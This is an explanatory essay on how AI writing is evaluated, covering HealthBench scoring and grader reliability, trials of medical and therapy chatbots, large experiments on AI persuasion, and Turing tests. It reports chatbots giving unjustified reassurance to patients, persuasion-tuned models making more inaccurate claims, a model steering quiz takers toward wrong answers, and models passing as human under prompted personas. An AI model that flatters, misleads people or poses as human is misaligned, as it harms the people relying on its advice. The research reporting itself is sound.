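HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, replaces overall impressions with lists of criteria. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped to create 5,000 conversations and about 48,000 criteria. As *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains, each criterion describes something a reply should or shouldn't contain and carries a positive or negative number of points. A grader, normally GPT-4.1, decides whether the reply meets it. The score for a conversation is

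score = points for all criteria met ÷ total positive points available

The bleach question from Ayers and colleagues' study illustrates how this works. The user had splashed bleach in one eye, which was now dry and irritated, and feared going blind. The physician replied that it sounded as if the user would be fine, that people should flush the eye after any chemical splash, and that Poison Control could help. ChatGPT recommended rinsing the eye for at least 15 minutes, listed symptoms that would call for medical attention, and said blindness was unlikely. Both replies are from the study, but the criteria below are invented for illustration.

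| Invented criterion | Points | Physician | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends rinsing the eye for at least 15 minutes | +8 | Not met | Met |
| Names symptoms that call for medical attention | +6 | Not met | Met |
| Mentions poison control | +4 | Met | Not met |
| Reassures the user without naming any warning signs | −4 | Met | Not met |
| Score | 18 available | 0 ÷ 18 = 0% | 14 ÷ 18 = 78% |

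The scores depend heavily on how the criteria are worded. If the first criterion had required only rinsing, with no set time, the physician would have scored 8 ÷ 18, or 44%. The three professionals who judged these replies by overall impression gave the physician 3.33 out of 5 for quality and ChatGPT 4.00, a much narrower gap than the one between 0% and 78%.

Outsiders mostly liked the approach. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, told Fierce Healthcare that physician-written criteria were "a very good way to do such evaluations" (*OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*). *GAPS* (2025) criticizes HealthBench for not explaining why some criteria are worth more than others and for not tying its criteria to medical evidence. It instead generates criteria from clinical guidelines. This would make the medical content of the criteria easier to defend,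 but guidelines are less helpful for judging how to speak to a frightened person.

A rubric also misses errors its writers didn't anticipate, so a reply recommending a dangerous eye drop would lose no points under the criteria above. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) tests for this by having one model plant errors in another's answers before grading, and argues that hallucinations expose blind spots in such rubrics.

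The wording of a rubric criterion can change a model's score. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, studied criteria in HealthBench Professional, a newer version of HealthBench, that require "at least one of the following" or "all of the following". They split each list into separate items, shared the points equally and regraded the same replies. In the "at least one" cases, scores on the affected conversations changed by up to 15.9 points, because a reply that mentioned one item out of four no longer got full credit. Across the whole test, the net change was less than three points, and the ranking of six models stayed the same. Rubric design therefore seems to be a bigger problem for claims like "the model scores 65%" than for claims that one model beats another.

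### Whether the grader agrees with doctors

OpenAI tested its grader on 34 criteria that many conversations share. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalyzed the data, in which 186 physicians gave 60,896 verdicts on whether a reply met a given criterion. Most cases received verdicts from two physicians, and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

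The measure of agreement is macro F1, which averages a grader's performance on "met" and "not met" so that the more common verdict can't dominate. Physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so a grader that marked every criterion as met would be right 77% of the time but have a macro F1 below 0.45. GPT-4.1 reached 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written search summaries, reran the check on a sample and got 0.707. Both scores roughly match the physicians' agreement with one another.

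But the check covers only the shared criteria. In the 3,474 HealthBench cases that *Does the Citation Matter?* graded, 85% of the criteria applied to a single conversation. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, had two physicians judge every criterion for its cases. They agreed on 75.6% of the criteria whose wording was identical for both. All of its model graders were stricter than the physicians' final verdicts. On 52 cases that overlap with HealthBench's data, the graders scored at most 0.674 against the original physicians, who scored 0.728 against one another. The sample is small, but it suggests that the graders are not quite as good as a second doctor.

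Borgohain and Mariathas also looked for the source of the physicians' disagreement. Differences in how strict the physicians were explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, while more than 80% was specific to the case. When a conversation left out information that a physician would want, the odds of disagreement more than doubled. Real medical uncertainty made no difference. Writing fuller cases could therefore make HealthBench's grades somewhat more consistent, but the cases would be less like the questions that patients send.

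### Scores from GPT-4o to GPT-6 Astra

HealthBench scores nearly doubled in less than a year, from 32 for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o to 60 for o3 in April 2025, and have hardly moved since. OpenAI's recent scores come from its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which also covers HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 conversations that clinicians might have with a chatbot. The Professional scores for GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 come from Wizwand's *Clinical Reasoning on HealthBench Professional (525 cases)* (2026), which attributes them to OpenAI.

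| Model | HealthBench, unadjusted | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 32 | |
| o3 | 60 | |
| GPT-5 | | 46.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | | 45.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | | 48.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 60.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 | 64.7 |

A longer reply has more chances to meet criteria, so OpenAI now adjusts for length. On HealthBench Professional it deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000. Astra's replies averaged 3,185 characters, and its unadjusted score was 68.2, so its adjusted score is

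68.2 − 1.47 × (3,185 − 2,000) ÷ 500 = 64.7

The Professional scores in the table include this adjustment for GPT-5.5 and later models, and may or may not include it for earlier ones. On the original HealthBench, Astra scores slightly lower than GPT-5.5 before adjustment but slightly higher after it, with 58.3 against 56.5.

OpenAI believes that HealthBench is approaching a noise ceiling, the point at which remaining differences between scores reflect inconsistent criteria and verdicts more than the quality of the replies. A ceiling near 60 out of 100 would make sense if many criteria record what one doctor would have liked to see and another would have left out, because no single reply of reasonable length could then satisfy them all. If so, the flat scores since o3 are weak evidence about whether health advice has improved. HealthBench's average also doesn't show how poor the worst replies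 are. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) notes that performance dropped by a third in the worst case, which matters more to a patient than the average does.

HealthBench Professional shows a large improvement, and OpenAI says that gains on it have predicted gains on the company's unpublished tests much better. The improvement calls for some caution because the steep rise came from models released after the benchmark's launch, when OpenAI could aim at the test. The three models OpenAI tested at launch, GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, scored within about two points of one another. Scores also depend on the setup. GPT-5.4 gained 11 points, to 59.0, when it ran inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's product for medical staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*.

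Physicians scored 43.7 on the same test, with unlimited time and web access. Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026), who built the benchmark, matched them to tasks in their own specialties. The criteria probably reward the thorough written replies that chatbots typically produce, since it is hard to believe that specialists under these conditions would meet less than half of what good medicine requires. OpenAI acknowledged a similar limitation in the original HealthBench, because doctors don't normally answer patients in chat-style essays. Becker's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* adds that OpenAI built the benchmark on which its own product came first. The physicians' score is a poor estimate of how models compare with a doctor in a consulting room, but the scores can still be used to compare models with each other.

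### What people do with the advice

HealthBench scores measure the quality of replies, but a good reply may not help the person who asked. Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested this in a randomized trial that *Nature Medicine* published in February 2026. According to Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*, 1,298 people in Britain worked through medical scenarios written by doctors. The researchers assigned each person to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group that could use whatever they normally would. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a family doctor.

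When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group on either measure. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that people who used search engines named the condition more often than the chatbot users did, over 40% of the time.

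On their own, the models did well mainly at diagnosis. They chose the right action only slightly more than half the time, and patients usually need to know what to do more urgently than they need the name of the disease. Better users could not have corrected all the models' wrong choices.

Most of the loss in diagnosis came from the conversation. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) lists three difficulties: people didn't know what to tell the model, small changes in wording produced very different answers, and replies mixed good advice with bad. Two participants described the same brain hemorrhage to GPT-4o. One wrote that "the worst headache ever" had come on suddenly, and the model correctly urged immediate care. The other mentioned a "terrible headache", and the model suggested it might be a migraine and recommended rest in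 a dark room, advice that could have killed a real patient.

A doctor would have asked whether the headache came on suddenly, so knowing when to ask is part of the skill that was lacking in the trial. HealthBench's physicians also disagreed on how to grade this skill in 30.0% of cases about seeking more context, a higher rate than for any other kind of criterion.

The participants had no real symptoms. A person in pain may describe it more fully than someone reading about a fictional patient, or may leave out more because she is afraid. The models also date from 2024, and OpenAI says its newer ones ask for missing information more often. Repeating the trial with the same scenarios and a current model would show whether this helps. The new trial would also need its own control group, since a search for symptoms now often returns an AI-written summary above the links.

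### Lay raters and the "AI" label

Other raters have also liked the chatbot's manner, as the professionals in Ayers and colleagues' study did. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, a large group of online participants read responses from the same kind of forum, rated the chatbot's as better and more empathic, and liked and trusted those responses more. Burns, Bice and colleagues (2026) note in *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots* that both physicians and consumers overwhelmingly preferred the chatbot's text in some earlier studies.

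So the two groups differ less here than they did over literary prose. Where they probably part is on accuracy. The evaluators of the drug queries found errors because they knew the pharmacology, while participants in the Oxford trial struggled to tell good recommendations from bad ones in the same reply. A lay rating of health advice is mainly evidence about how the advice comes across. (Online participants reading a stranger's question are also only stand-ins for patients, who have more at stake.)

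Readers' beliefs about the author also affected their ratings. In the same study, participants saw an author label on each response, which was sometimes false. They rated responses as more empathic when they believed a physician had written them, regardless of the real author. They gave the highest ratings to chatbot responses labeled as written by a physician.

Blind ratings are the right way to compare two texts, because they keep the raters' opinions of AI out of the result. They are a worse guide to how much comfort a chatbot gives in practice, since its users know they are talking to one. Ratings of replies labeled as AI are also harder to compare over time. If people get used to AI advice, the penalty for the label may shrink, and ratings would rise even if the replies stayed the same. If distrust grew, ratings would fall. A study could separate changes in the writing from changes in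 public attitudes by collecting both blind and labeled ratings every year.

### Counseling by the reply, the session and the symptom

*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* coded the forum responses and found that the chatbot's had more validation, more praise for seeking help, more signs of active listening and less directive language. Counselors use these skills, and any reader can spot them in a paragraph, but a single kind reply is a small part of counseling. Whether the skills help depends on what comes next. Validation may get a client talking, but a counselor should not validate every belief, including the harmful ones.

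A therapist who reads a whole session can judge whether the counselor returned to something the client mentioned in passing, or failed to follow up on a hint about suicide. Automated tests now cover parts of that judgment. According to Dixit and Hosseini, MentalHealthBench has 1,215 conversations in eleven languages and 5,262 criteria written by mental-health experts. Thirty-nine percent of the criteria deduct points.

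Each MentalHealthBench score still rates a single reply to a conversation. OpenAI's system card for Astra reports a longer test, in which simulated users talk with the model over many turns and the score is the share of the model's messages that comply with safety policy. Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. This is useful evidence about harm, but a chatbot could comply with every policy without helping the user.

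Clinical trials directly measure how much a chatbot helps by tracking changes in symptoms. The first trial of a generative therapy chatbot tested Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College built. According to CTBH's *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, the researchers used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with major depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that 106 people used Therabot and that symptoms among those with depression fell by 51% on average. Users also said they could trust and communicate with it to a degree comparable to working with a professional.

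The 51% fall in depression symptoms is a change over time, not the effect of the chatbot. People often join a trial when they feel especially bad, and many would have improved anyway. If depression on the waiting list had fallen by 20%, for instance, Therabot would account for about 31 points of the 51. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that Therabot reduced symptoms more than the waiting list did for all three conditions. But people on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, and the trial had no group with a human therapist. The trial supports the claim that Therabot is better than waiting, but it can't show that Therabot is as good as a therapist or that a general chatbot would work equally well.

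Trials like this are also too slow and small to follow model generations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, a trial needs about

people per group = 16 ÷ d²

Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two versions of a chatbot would require 400 people per group, almost four times the size of Therabot's groups. Both versions would probably be obsolete by the time such a trial ended.

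### Room left at the top

Ratings of single replies were already high in 2023. ChatGPT averaged 4.13 out of 5 for quality and 3.65 for empathy, so later models could gain less than a point on quality but more on empathy. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* reports a similar comparison with newer models, based on ratings of ten qualities. More than 90% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings were favorable on nine of the ten qualities. GPT-5 reached that level on seven, and empathy was among the three where it did not. For physicians' Reddit replies, at least 45% of ratings were unfavorable on nine qualities.

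The two studies use scales too different for their scores to be compared directly. Still, GPT-5's result is hard to reconcile with the idea that empathy rises automatically with general ability. It fits better with the view that a model's manner depends on post-training choices, as its default prose seems to. Short forum replies are also now too weak a baseline to distinguish good models from better ones.

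OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) compared successive models with a stronger baseline, replies written by physicians with unlimited time and internet access. Across 3,500 reviewed responses, a separate panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above both the physicians and the older models. This is the most direct evidence that clinicians' ratings have continued to rise, but it comes from the company that sells the model, and the announcement's text doesn't give the size of the improvement.

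Higher ratings are weaker evidence of good advice if warmth produces them. In one example from Ayers and colleagues, a person had hit their head on a metal bar. The physician listed danger signs and said to rush to the emergency room if any appeared. The three raters gave this reply 4.67 for quality and ChatGPT's 4.33, but all of them preferred ChatGPT's, which scored twice as high on empathy. They may have been right, since a frightened person might read a kinder reply more carefully, but their preference measured something other than the quality of the information.

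Another person had swallowed a toothpick. ChatGPT told them that, without symptoms, it was safe to assume the toothpick had passed through the digestive system. A lack of symptoms doesn't establish that, and the physician's shorter reply didn't claim it. All three raters again preferred ChatGPT's reply, giving it an average of 4.67 for quality. Reassurance is pleasant to read whether or not it is justified, much as flattery can win votes in an arena.

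Warmth may also be a weaker sign of quality in a chatbot's reply than in a physician's. The correlation between quality and empathy ratings was 0.59 for physicians' replies and 0.32 for ChatGPT's. A doctor who makes an effort to be kind has probably put effort into the answer too, but a chatbot can produce a kind tone without extra effort. Researchers could test how far warmth misleads people by writing warm and plain versions of the same advice, planting an error in half of them, and counting how often patients and clinicians notice it.

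## Measuring persuasion by changes in attitudes and behavior

Persuasion is as open-ended as fiction, but researchers can measure its effect by checking whether people change their stated opinions or give money, without asking anyone to rate the argument. Ratings can miss the effect on the reader, as when a health reply scores highly for quality and kindness but leaves the patient no better informed. Trials of counseling chatbots also measure effects, by tracking symptoms, but a persuasion experiment takes only about 15 minutes per person, so researchers can run tens of thousands of conversations and compare many models at once.

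### The attitude-change experiment

Suppose the topic is whether Britain should raise the state pension age. Participants first rate their agreement from 0 to 100, often on several questions whose scores the researchers average. Software then randomly assigns each person to an AI that argues for the change, a human who does the same, or a control conversation on a neutral topic. After exchanging messages for ten or fifteen minutes, everyone answers the same questions again.

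persuasive effect = average attitude after persuasion − average attitude after the control conversation

Suppose all three groups start at an average of 40. Afterward, the AI's group averages 53, the human's group 47 and the control group 41. Compared with the control group, the AI's effect is 12 points and the human's is 6. Measuring from the starting average would overstate the AI's effect as 13 points, because the control group, which talked about something else, also rose by one.

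Researchers usually also adjust for each person's starting attitude, which removes much of the noise. If the remaining differences between people were about 25 points, groups of 1,000 would give each effect a margin of error of about 2 points. That is enough to distinguish an effect of 12 points from one of 6, but not two models whose effects are a point apart. Like a win rate, the average change doesn't show whether everyone moved a little or a few people moved a lot.

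### What made models more persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran this experiment with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political positions. The average effect across conditions was 9.4 points. Talking with GPT-4o shifted people's views 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how much each of several changes added to a model's effect.

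| Change | Added effect, in points | Effect without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computation in pretraining | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o (March 2025 against August 2024) | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| Selecting replies with a reward model for persuasion (open models) | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Information about the individual listener | 0.4 | 8.5 |

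The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size, yet they differed by more than the 3.2 points the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computation. The March version moved people by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok 3, both of which the researchers believed were considerably larger. Persuasiveness therefore depends heavily on a company's post-training choices, as default prose style does.

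The reward model learned from 56,283 conversations which replies changed people's minds. Using it raised a small Llama model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Its training data recorded the replies' effects on people, whereas developers have trouble building dependable reward models for fiction.

Facts also worked better than the rhetorical techniques that psychologists recommend. Models instructed to appeal to the listener's moral values did worse than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Across prompts, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

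### More claims and more errors

Many of those claims were false. The researchers had a model with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81% of the claims accurate, but accuracy tended to fall where persuasion rose. When prompted to use facts and evidence, the March version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other prompts. The newer post-training that made GPT-4o more persuasive also lowered its share of accurate claims by 12.5 percentage points.

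The researchers estimated that a model designed for maximum persuasion would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed. In the conditions closest to this design, the AI made 22 checkable claims per conversation and about 30% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16% across all conditions.

The falsehoods probably didn't make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Inaccurate claims also had no detectable extra effect once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. A likelier explanation is that a model that has to produce two dozen facts in a short chat runs out of accurate ones. But a shift in attitude counts the same whether a true or a false statistic caused it. On attitude scores alone, the newer GPT-4o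 looks clearly better than the older one, although a larger share of its claims were wrong.

### Debaters, canvassers and real money

A later series of experiments compared AI with much stronger human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, held between October 2025 and May 2026. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The human persuaders were ordinary people, winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, world championship debaters and professional canvassers. Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

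The experts competed for £1,000 bonuses, so they had good reason to try. The 19 canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers, also earned £140 an hour and received the topics a week in advance. They moved people by 6.9 points, and the AI moved people by 5.9 points more.

Debaters also lost to the AI, so the researchers gave them a coaching tool that let them practice against it, review their past performance and see what the AI would have written at key moments. The AI still won. In another condition, the researchers slowed the AI to the debaters' pace, with messages averaging about 51 words and a delay of about 92 seconds before each one. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the coached debaters could then tie with the AI.

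The AI's advantage therefore seems to come largely from how much information it can deliver in a few minutes. That is useful to anyone who uses AI to persuade, but it is weak evidence that the AI argues better than a debater, sentence for sentence. The chat format also put the humans at a disadvantage. They couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, and canvassers who were used to talking to people in person had to rely on text alone. Making more claims doesn't necessarily mean making more errors. Accuracy varied widely between models, and some were more accurate on average than the human persuaders.

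Opinions are easy to change when nothing depends on them, so the last experiment measured donations. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Claude Opus 4.6 had instructions to explain what a donation achieves.

In the results published in June 2026, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.4 pence compared with a control conversation, and the AI raised it by 17.2 pence. In the revised paper of November, the AI's effect is more than three times the canvassers'. This ratio is less certain than the difference in pence, because the canvassers' effect may be close to zero. In the June results, the uncertainty range for their effect was 0 to 12.8 pence, while the range for the AI's 10.8 pence lead was 6.4 to 15.1 pence.

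Purchases can also be used to measure persuasion. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports an experiment in which 20% of people would have ended up with a sponsored book if they had chosen at random. The actual share ranged from 22% to 61% across the five conditions. Effect sizes depend on how much people care about the question as well as on the persuader's skill, and most people care less about which book they get than about immigration or the monarchy. A larger shift in book choices than a 12-point change in political opinion therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the persuader was more skilled.

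### Is there a trend across generations?

Earlier studies used weaker opponents and older models. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 Americans debate social and political issues with another person or with GPT-4, which sometimes received personal information about its opponent. With that information, GPT-4 had 81% higher odds than a human of increasing the opponent's agreement. The often-quoted claim that it won 64% of the time restates this result (1.81 ÷ 2.81 = 0.644) and leaves out ties. Without personal information, GPT-4's lead was too small to distinguish from chance.

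Salvi and colleagues originally reported that personal information significantly improved GPT-4's results. They withdrew this claim in a September 2026 *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error. Their study therefore no longer conflicts with the much larger British study, in which personalization added less than half a point.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared the persuasiveness of language models and ordinary people. Participants took a ten-question quiz, with two possible answers to each question, while a persuader tried to steer them toward an answer that might be right or wrong. Human persuaders earned money when participants followed them, and participants earned money for correct answers. Participants followed Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67.5% of the time and human persuaders 59.9%. In a follow-up,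 DeepSeek-V3 was not clearly more persuasive than the humans overall.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that GPT-4o's text was no more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers, and that its spoken conversations had 65% of the effect of conversations with a person.

| AI persuader | Human persuaders | Paid to win? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no personal data | Ordinary people | No | No clear difference |
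| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Ordinary people | Yes | 67.5% followed the AI, 59.9% the human |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Ordinary people | Yes | No clear difference |
| Models of 2025 and 2026 | Professional canvassers | Yes | About 12.8 points for the AI, 6.9 for the human |

The table suggests that AI progressed rapidly, from rough parity with unpaid amateurs to a clear lead over well-paid professionals. Some of this progress is probably real, because AI's lead grew clearer even as the human opponents became stronger. But the rows are hard to compare because they differ in task, format and outcome, and nobody can convert odds of agreement or quiz answers into points on an attitude scale. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled earlier comparisons and found almost no average difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. The results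 varied with the model, the type of conversation and the subject, though the analysis covered few studies.

The two Hackenburg studies can be compared more closely because both used a 0 to 100 scale, British policy questions and typed conversations. In the 2025 study, models prompted to use facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points on average. In the canvasser experiment, the newer models, with the same kind of prompt, moved them by 12.8. The difference of about 2 points could easily come from the topics, because the older study covered 707 positions and the newer one only ten. Topics can make a much larger difference than that. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that chatbots shifted Trump supporters toward Kamala Harris by almost 4 points, but moved opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to 10.

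A small rise in points could reflect a large improvement in models. Some theories of communication hold that people can be persuaded only so far, in which case a much better persuader might gain only a point or two. The best evidence of progress comes from testing models side by side. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work by Durmus and others in which each model generation was more persuasive than the last, and Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently the best performer in the 2026 experiments. Including the same old downloadable model in every new experiment would provide the fixed reference point that these studies lack.

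### Persistence and attention

In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, which is long-lasting by the standards of political persuasion. In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again, typically five months after the participants had talked with the canvassers or the AI and ten months after the earlier experiments. The effects had shrunk substantially for both AI and human persuaders. When given a new £1 bonus, people who had talked with the fundraisers or the AI no longer gave detectably more than the control group.

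Participants also listened more patiently than most voters would. They earned about £12 an hour and stayed in political conversations for a median of 14 minutes, whereas someone at home can leave at any time. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organization Forethought, Linch (2026) concludes that AI's advantage probably doesn't extend outside the lab. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) also notes that research has focused on public policy and on samples from the United States and Britain.

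Paying participants to listen is a smaller problem when comparing models, since every model gets equally patient listeners. It could still affect the ranking, because a model that wins by making 37 claims in 15 minutes might lose outside the study to one that makes a single good point before the listener leaves.

### Persuading someone and advising them well

The questions in the quiz experiment had correct answers, so the results show how persuasion affected people's judgment. Participants who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the questions right.

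| Persuader | Accuracy when steered to the right answer | Accuracy when steered to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Claude helped people more when it argued for the truth and harmed them more when it didn't, raising accuracy by 12.2 points in one case and lowering it by 15.1 in the other. If it argued for the right answer a fraction q of the time, people would break even when

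12.2 × q = 15.1 × (1 − q), or q ≈ 0.55

Someone advised by such a persuader would therefore do better alone unless the persuader was right more than about 55% of the time, yet its persuasion score would stay high whether or not the advice helped.

Some of what made Claude persuasive would be a fault in an adviser, who should sound certain only when there is reason to be. Liu and colleagues found that Claude's advantage was partly associated with words of total certainty, such as "completely", though they counted words without considering how Claude used them.

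People did learn to discount bad advice. Claude's lead over human persuaders began at about 13 points and shrank by about one point with each question. After participants stayed confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, their compliance with its advice fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. A single conversation about pensions gives people no such chance to catch the AI giving bad advice, so the standard experiment can't show whether they would keep trusting a model.

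*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which deceives them. An attitude scale can't separate the two, and even honest persuasion starts from a conclusion someone else has chosen. An experiment on advice would let the model reach its own conclusion. Participants would answer difficult questions with known answers, discuss them with an old or a new model that had not been assigned a side, and answer again. If they improved more with the new model, it would be the better adviser on those questions, even if it changed fewer minds.

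## Whether people can tell AI from human conversation and prose

Participants in the persuasion experiments didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. Other researchers ask people to guess. These researchers can check the guesses because they know who wrote what, and they don't have to decide what makes a conversation or an essay good. Detection is therefore a convenient proxy test for writing, and it has the longest history of any test in this field.

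### One interrogator and two witnesses

The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the conversational version in 1950 as a substitute for the question of whether machines can think. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two witnesses at once, a person and a machine, and both try to convince her that they are human. When the time is up, she has to choose one of them as the human. The machine's win rate is the share of games in which she chooses it, which would be 50% if she were guessing.

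Many experiments use a simpler version of the Turing test, in which the interrogator judges a single witness to be human or machine. The result then depends on how suspicious the interrogator is. If people come to expect AI everywhere, they will call more witnesses machines, which will lower the scores of real people as well as AIs. Asking the interrogator which of two witnesses is human removes this problem.

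*Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) used the one-witness version on a public website and analyzed 4,730 games of up to five minutes. Interrogators recognized real people as human only 66% of the time. GPT-4 passed as human in 6% to 50% of games, depending on its prompt, and GPT-3.5 in 20% at best. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, was included as a baseline and passed in 22%. Without such a baseline, a high score for GPT-4 could just mean that interrogators weren't paying attention.

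*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), the follow-up study, had 500 paid participants play once each. GPT-4 scored 54%, GPT-3.5 50%, ELIZA 22% and real people 67%. GPT-3.5 scored closer to GPT-4 than it had in the first study a few months earlier, but the follow-up used a newer version of GPT-3.5, a reworked prompt and a different kind of interrogator, any of which could have raised its score.

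### From GPT-4o to GPT-5

In earlier three-party tests with older models, interrogators picked out the machine more than 90% of the time. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran 1,023 five-minute games with 126 psychology students and 158 paid online participants. Some models received only a basic prompt, which told them to convince the interrogator that they were human and gave them background such as recent news. Others also received the persona of a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. A later round of 15-minute games with 205 paid participants used GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn.

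| Machine's win rate | Students, 5 minutes | Paid participants, 5 minutes | Paid participants, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | |
| GPT-5 with persona | | | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | |
| Llama 3.1 405B, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

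Each percentage is based on 53 to 151 games, so the margins of error are about 7 to 12 points. Even so, the persona clearly mattered more than the model. Across both groups, GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games with the persona and 36% without it. With the basic prompt, GPT-4.5's win rate was only about 15 points higher than GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA.

Jones and Bergen argue that this dependence on the prompt doesn't undermine the result, because every program needs instructions of some kind and developers could train the same behavior into a model. That is a fair defense of the claim that machines can pass. But a low score may reflect a lack of instructions rather than a lack of ability, so models are hard to compare unless each has the best prompt anyone can find for it.

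The longer games show that the models didn't need a tight time limit to pass, but they are less helpful for comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4.5. Among paid participants, GPT-5's win rate was 16.2 points lower than GPT-4.5's had been, before rounding. But Llama, which hadn't changed, also dropped 9.1 points, and ELIZA dropped 10.6. Either of those drops could be chance, but together they suggest that 15 minutes of questioning, or a warier group of participants, made the test harder for every machine. GPT-4.5's win rate had been 11 points higher than Llama's, and GPT-5's was 4 points higher, so there is no sign that GPT-5 was the better imitator.

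### What a score above 50% means

If a machine behaved exactly like a randomly chosen participant, interrogators would judge it to be the human half the time. GPT-4.5's win rate of 73% therefore shows that they noticed a difference between it and the people but misread it. An interrogator who learned this could reverse her verdicts and be right 73% of the time.

A judge who mistakes the machine for the person is wrong about how people behave, or about how machines do. Some participants chose ELIZA as the human because it was sarcastic or, as one put it, because they didn't think AI "would be so rude." Jones and Bergen point out that real people differ too, so a particularly chatty or funny participant might also win most games against other people. They add that the human witnesses might have matched GPT-4.5 if told to play an introverted 19-year-old. A high win rate therefore doesn't prove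 that a machine is unlike every human, or that it is more human than the people it beat.

The scale therefore measures progress only up to 50%. A rise from 20% to 50% means that a model has become harder to tell from a person. A further rise to 73% means that it has learned to exploit a stereotype, which makes it less like the average participant.

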